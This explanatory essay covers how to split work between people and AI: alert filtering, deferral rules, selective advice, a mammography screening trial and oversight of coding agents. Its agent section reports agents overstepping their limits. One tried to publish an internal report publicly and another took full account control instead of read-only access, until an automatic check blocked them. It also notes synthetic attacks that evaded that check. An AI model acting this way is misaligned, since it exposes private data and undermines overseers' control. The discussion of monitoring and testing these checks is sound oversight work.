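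Dismissals can still suggest which alerts to examine. *ConceptRM* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a small set of expert judgments to clean up users' noisy feedback before training a filter on it. *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support* describes software at Vanderbilt that looked for patterns in people's responses to alerts and wrote its suggestions as readable rules. Experts then discarded the bad suggestions, and the rest could have removed 9.3% of alerts. A person can question a rule such as "don't show this alert to the night pharmacist" before it takes effect, which is much harder with a filter that gives only a score.

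### Removing alerts safely

A change to the alerts should first run silently. For a month, the insurance office could show the reviewer every alert as before, while the software records which ones the new rule would have hidden. This takes little extra work and puts no customer at extra risk.

Next, an expert should judge the alerts that the rule would hide, without knowing how the reviewer responded to them. In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*, hospital pharmacists assessed 1,799 alerts and found only 105 (5.8%) both correct and relevant to the patient. They also reviewed each patient's medicines themselves and proposed 244 changes, of which 158 were unrelated to any alert. The hospital could therefore remove most of its alerts and still have a serious problem with what its software misses.

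If the insurance expert reads all 300 low-rated letters and finds 6 errors, the rate is 2%, with an interval of 0.9% to 4.3%. That interval includes the break-even rate of 2.5%, so the audit doesn't settle whether to hide these alerts. If every error costs $200, the choice matters little, because the best estimate is that hiding the alerts saves only $300. But the expert should also look at what the errors are. If one of the six wrongly denies a family $8,000 for flood damage, hiding the alerts saves $1,500, but the six errors cost $9,000. The office could then keep alerts for large claims and hide the rest.

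After the change takes effect, the software should still show a random 5% or so of the alerts it would otherwise hide. If an expert judges these too, they provide ongoing evidence about the hidden ones. For alerts about possible disasters, even a small chance of hiding a real one may be too much, so the office should keep showing all of them.

The office should also track the effect on customers by counting complaints and wrong letters as well as clicks, and it should measure the effect on staff separately. Xie, Liu and He (2026) argue in *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* that nurse managers need measures that distinguish the burden of alerts from other burdens, such as monitor alarms and data-quality work. An organisation with several departments can introduce the change in one department at a time, in random order, as the Dutch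 trial did. This makes it easier to attribute any difference in outcomes to the change.

McCoy and colleagues advise making only one or a few changes at a time and keeping the old version so staff can restore it quickly. Each change also needs an owner and a review date, because the work around an alert can change, as it did when the Mayo Clinic relaxed its masking rules. If nobody has reviewed the change by that date, the safest default is to switch the old alert back on.

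## How should work be divided between people and the AI?

People should review the cases where their review prevents the most harm, and these need not be the cases that the AI most often gets wrong. Suppose the insurance office can afford 100 reviews a day and sends its other letters out unread. The AI writes three kinds of letter:

| | Medical disputes | Storm claims | Routine letters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
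| Letters per day | 100 | 60 | 840 |
| AI's error rate | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Reviewer's catch rate | 10% | 60% | 90% |
| Harm from an error | $600 | $500 | $200 |
| Harm avoided per review | $18 | $30 | $3.60 |

The last row multiplies the three above it. Storm claims have the highest product, though they don't have the highest error rate, catch rate or harm. The office should therefore review all 60 storm claims and use the other 40 reviews for medical disputes, which would avoid $2,520 of harm a day. Using all 100 reviews for medical disputes, where the AI does worst, would avoid $1,800, and choosing letters at random would avoid about $660. At $5 a review, routine letters aren't worth reading even if the reviewer has time to spare.

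The office should also subtract the harm from bad changes, separately for each kind of letter. A reviewer who spoiled 5% of the correct medical letters would cause $21 of harm per review (0.70 × 5% × $600) and prevent only $18 of harm. The office would do better to leave those letters alone or give them to somebody else. A nurse who could correct half of their errors would prevent $90 of harm per review, three times as much as the reviewer prevents on storm claims.

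A few of the 100 reviews should still go to randomly chosen routine letters. If a software update raised the AI's error rate on those letters to 20%, reviewing them would become the best use of the reviewer's time, worth $36 per review. An office that never read them wouldn't find out.

### Deferral rules

A deferral rule selects which cases the system passes to a person. The simplest rule selects every case in which the AI's confidence falls below a threshold. This repeats the mistake of sending the reviewer all the medical disputes, because a person may be no better than the AI at the low-confidence cases.

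A better rule compares the AI's chance of being right about a case with the person's. Suppose the AI has a 60% chance of reading one X-ray correctly and the doctor has a 55% chance. For another X-ray, the figures are 85% and 95%. The AI should read the first X-ray and pass the second to the doctor, even though the AI is much more likely to be right about the second than the first. Madras and colleagues (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020) developed methods that learn such a rule from past cases.

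These methods choose between the AI alone and the person alone. They also treat the person's accuracy as fixed, but people may behave differently depending on which cases they get and what the AI tells them. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) therefore measured how people respond to the AI before deciding how to divide the work.

### Letting the AI decide when it is confident

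In their experiment, members of the public judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. GPT-4o, a leading model when the experiment ran in 2024, estimated the probability that each was true. The researchers adjusted these estimates so that, for example, about 90% of the statements rated at 90% were true.

When the AI's figure was 50%, the AI alone would have been right half the time, and people who saw the figure were right 62% of the time. But when it was below 33% or above 69%, people did worse than if they had simply copied the AI. That suggests letting the AI decide the confident cases and giving people the rest. A second round of the experiment tested this division against others:

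| Who decides | Correct | Human time per statement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People without AI advice | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People with AI advice on every statement | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| AI alone | 73.3% | None |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with its advice | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its advice | 74.7% | 16 seconds |

The best division was more accurate than giving people advice on every statement and took less than half the time. It also achieved complementarity, meaning that people and the AI together did better than either alone. Most of the benefit came from giving each statement to whichever of them was better at it. The advice contributed almost nothing, since withholding it in the uncertain cases lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points, which could be chance.

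The benefit may not be worth the labour. For every 1,000 statements, the best division produces 16 more right answers than the AI alone and takes about 5.6 hours of human work, or 21 minutes per extra right answer.

People did badly when the AI was confident partly because they trusted their own judgment too much. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting people's distrust of the AI would have added only 0.1. People also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI was most unsure.

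An earlier study by Agarwal and other colleagues found the opposite problem among radiologists, who weighed their own evidence about right but gave the AI's too little weight. The estimates imply that radiologists would treat AI evidence favouring disease by nine to one as less than two to one, while the fact-checkers would treat equally strong AI evidence as about six to one. Radiologists would treat their own nine-to-one evidence as about seven to one, and the fact-checkers would treat theirs as about 34 to one. Professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs may overestimate their abilities but trust the advice. If so, radiologists need better reasons to trust the AI, and amateurs need to learn how often they are wrong.

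The best division also changes as the AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues recalculated it for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, which judged 86.4% of the statements correctly with access to the web. The new division would give people 13.9% of the statements instead of 45.5%, and would raise accuracy by only about 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone. Asking people to decide every statement with the AI's advice would lower accuracy to 83.0%.

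These are predictions based on how people responded in 2024, and nobody has tested them on new participants. The researchers also checked 20 of the model's apparent errors and attributed 12 to a wrong or ambiguous answer key, so the model's real error rate may be closer to 5% than 14%, which would leave people even fewer errors to correct.

### When advice does more harm than good

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, explain mathematically why advice can make a person's decisions worse:

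benefit of AI advice = value of its new information − penalty for using it badly

The penalty in their main example comes from counting the same evidence twice. Suppose a doctor at first thinks a patient is as likely to be ill as not, then sees an X-ray that raises the chance to 80%, or odds of four to one. An AI that has read the same X-ray also reports 80%. This adds no new information, but the doctor might treat it as independent evidence and multiply the odds to sixteen to one, or 94%. The doctor would then be too confident, even though the AI's advice was correct.

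Two independent sources of evidence can be very valuable together, even if neither is much use alone. Suppose a disease affects one person in 1,000, and the doctor and the AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one of them has examined the patient and suspects the disease, the chance of illness is 6.5%. If both suspect it based on separate evidence, the chance is 83%, which may be high enough to justify treatment.

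The best arrangement therefore depends on how much of the AI's information the person already has, as well as on how good the AI is. The formulas give these results when the person's own evidence is as informative as the background knowledge that everyone starts with:

| AI's information that the person already has | Person alone is best | Person with AI advice is best | AI alone is best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
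| 45% | Never | AI up to 1.5 times as informative as the person | Above 1.5 times |
| 67% | AI below 0.7 times as informative | From 0.7 to 1.1 times | Above 1.1 times |
| 85% | AI less informative than the person | Never | AI more informative than the person |

If people used advice perfectly, a person working with the AI would never do worse than either alone. Amin and colleagues' conclusion that an improving AI eventually does better without the person depends on their assumption that people keep double-counting. Training might reduce this mistake. Developers could build AI tools that concentrate on what people miss, as Moehring suggests in an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy. The model is theoretical, and an office would need to measure the overlap before using the table to assign work.

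### Advising people only when they need it

A person who has to make every decision may do better if the AI gives advice only some of the time. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2023) asked 1,096 online participants to predict whether defendants would violate the terms of their pretrial release. Participants first made their own prediction. A program then compared it with the algorithm's prediction, and showed them the algorithm's only when the program predicted that doing so would help, which was in 37% of cases.

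| | Accuracy score | Advice accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No advice | 0.560 | |
| Advice on every case | 0.578 | 31% |
| Advice on randomly chosen cases | 0.578 | 68% |
| Advice when likely to help | 0.622 | 74% |

(The score is 1 minus the average error, so a perfect predictor would get 1. The algorithm alone got about 0.60.)

Showing people advice less often made them much more willing to accept it, even when the cases with advice were chosen at random. This fits the evidence that people respond less to frequent alerts. But accuracy was higher than with constant advice only when the program chose well which cases to give advice on.

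Selective advice improved overall accuracy but increased one kind of error. Participants wrongly predicted a violation for 23% of the defendants who complied, compared with 38% when they always got advice. But they missed 51% of the defendants who did violate their terms, up from 42%. A court that worried mainly about new crimes might prefer constant advice despite its lower overall accuracy.

*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) also found that targeted advice worked best in a simulated hiring task. Recommendations designed to influence only the cases where people were unsure led to better decisions than either people or an algorithm made alone. Both experiments used online participants, so they don't show how a judge or an experienced manager would respond.

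### Asking about part of a case

A person needn't take over a whole case. The AI can assess all of it and ask a person about the parts where human judgment would add most. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, work out which parts those are. In the simplest version of their model, the value of asking a person about one part is

(effect on the final decision)² × variation in the human judgment that the AI can't predict

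Suppose an AI helps to review scientific papers, and the aim is to predict the overall score that human reviewers would give. The AI rates every paper's clarity exactly two points higher than people do. Anyone can correct this large gap by subtracting two, so asking a person about clarity adds nothing. When rating the strength of the evidence, the AI gives every paper a 6, while human ratings range from 2 to 10. The average gap may be zero, but the AI's rating doesn't help identify the good papers.

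If the part of a person's rating of the evidence that the AI can't predict has a variance of 4, and each point changes the overall score by 0.5, then asking the person about the evidence is worth 0.5² × 4 = 1. If the variance is also 4 for the paper's potential for future work, but each point changes the overall score by only 0.1, asking about that is worth 0.1² × 4 = 0.04. Under this rule, the AI works alone on parts where it already predicts the human view or where that view hardly affects the overall score, and a person helps with the others.

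Tan and colleagues tested the rule on 3,408 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, each with ten aspects to judge. Human judgments on the best three aspects, combined with the AI's ratings of all ten, predicted the overall score almost as well as human judgments on all ten. Choosing the aspects on which people and the AI disagreed most gave substantially worse predictions.

A language model extracted the "human" judgments of the three aspects from existing reviews, and nobody asked reviewers about those aspects directly. This probably made the predictions look too accurate, although the result also held when the judgments and the score came from different reviewers. The best three aspects were the same for every paper, so a conference could get the benefit with a short fixed list of questions, without software to choose them for each paper.

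### Fewer readings per mammogram

The Swedish MASAI trial tested a new division of work on real patients. It randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to AI-supported screening. The software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

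*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results. The workload figure comes from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

| | Two radiologists | AI-supported screening |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Radiologists' reading workload | 100 | 56 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |
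| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings | 93 | 82 |
| The same per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |

Interval cancers, which appear between screenings, matter because they are typically more aggressive and include those that radiologists missed. There were 12% fewer with AI support, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so AusDoc's headline that AI "cuts" them is too strong. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse on this measure, and it did. Radiologists did 44% less reading with AI support, and screening still found a larger share of the cancers.

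The percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other group, a difference of 76, yet the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the additional cancers might otherwise have been found at the next screening, in which case finding them sooner may have helped. Others might never have caused harm, and the women would have had treatment they didn't need. Two years of follow-up can't show how many there were of each.

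The trial changed both how many radiologists read each mammogram and what they saw, so it can't separate the effect of sorting the mammograms from that of marking suspicious areas. The sorting should help even if radiologists give the AI's opinion too little weight, because it only determines how many of them read each mammogram. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so the results don't show that the AI could safely clear any woman without a radiologist.

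### From approving steps to setting boundaries

AI agents can produce more work than people have time to read. By August 2026, Anthropic employees were directing six hours of agent work for every hour they worked themselves, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. In *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that 80% of the delays in sessions came from agents waiting for a person.

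Employees responded with what Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work", such as building tools that show what the agents are doing. People can also make fewer but larger decisions. Suppose an agent takes 300 steps to finish a task. Approving every step, at ten seconds each, takes 50 minutes. The user could instead spend 5 minutes on the plan, 5 on setting boundaries and 40 on checking the finished work.

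Each of these catches different mistakes. Reviewing the plan is the easiest way to discover that the agent has misunderstood the task, but it can't catch problems that arise later. Anthropic describes an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website instead. Another was supposed to set up read-only access to billing records but chose a role with full control of the account. In both cases, a person could have approved a sensible plan without preventing the mistake, but auto mode's check stopped the action.

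A boundary works in such cases because it applies to every step, including those nobody foresaw. Auto mode's check is designed never to approve sending secrets or private code outside the organisation, even if the user has asked for it, so the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. If the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session and the agent can't make progress, the program goes back to asking the user to approve actions. This is a form of deferral, since repeated blocks suggest that the task needs a person's judgment.

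These incidents show what a boundary can catch but not how often it succeeds. The check also needs testing against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, devised synthetic attacks, of which the check missed 12% before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterward.

Reviewing work after it is finished works well when people can still undo the mistakes. The self-driving company Nuro runs research agents overnight and has engineers review the resulting code in the morning. But faster agents create more to review. Anthropic reports that among business customers who adopted auto mode, users produced about 25% more sets of code changes. If total review time stayed the same, each set would get about 20% less of it. Anthropic doesn't report whether the quality of the changes was different, and people who chose auto mode may have been more productive anyway.

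A team that can't read everything its agents finish faces the same choice as the insurance office with its 100 reviews. It should read the changes where a mistake would do the most harm and a reviewer is likely to notice it, and check a sample of the rest.

### Keeping people where they correct little

A person who rarely corrects anything can still be worth keeping, partly because an AI can fail in many cases at once. Suppose 1% of an AI's insurance letters are normally wrong, and a reviewer reads 20 random letters a day and catches 60% of the errors in them. The reviewer makes about one correction every eight days. If a change in the law then makes half of the letters wrong, the reviewer has a 99.9% chance of catching at least one error that day, and the office can stop the letters before thousands more go out. Since 20 reviews a day are enough for this protection, it doesn't justify reading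 every letter. It also doesn't work for a single disastrous action, such as deleting a database, which needs a boundary or careful approval beforehand.

Customers may also want somebody to answer for a decision, which an office can provide through appeals without having a person approve every letter in advance. Customers who don't realise their letter is wrong won't appeal, so the office still needs to check a random sample of letters.

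Keeping people involved may also slow the loss of skill that Mitchell and colleagues warn about. New staff may be especially affected, because companies often give them the simple tasks that an AI can do. 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news article on the Anthropic study, reports that junior posts made up 27% of the company's technical hires in early 2025 and 9% in 2026. An organisation can preserve skills by having people work through cases the AI has already decided, without seeing its answers, and then compare their answers with the AI's. This takes time but doesn't reduce accuracy, since the AI's decision can stand unless the comparison reveals a mistake.

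Finally, the law may require oversight whatever its measured value. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, guard against relying on it too much, reject or reverse its output, and stop it. The article doesn't generally require a person to approve every output, but when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. According to The National Law Review, an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system.

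Critics of such arrangements reply that a reviewer who approves everything without really checking is worse than none, because other people rely on the check. Noti and Chen cite many experiments in which people were poor at recognising when an algorithm was wrong, and propose giving more of that task to software. In Anthropic's approval study, human review raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. If a company with a human approver relaxed its automatic check so that it caught even one percentage point fewer dangerous commands, the two together would probably catch fewer than the stricter check alone.

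This is a good argument against nominal review, but it doesn't apply to a reviewer who has the time, information and authority to change the result. An organisation can find out which kind of review it has by planting errors and measuring how many the reviewers catch, and it can publish the catch rate. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists oversight of agents' actions as one of three things the public should be able to track. If the reviewers catch almost nothing, the organisation should stop presenting their approval as a safeguard. Where the law requires effective oversight, the organisation would then have to improve the review or stop using the system.
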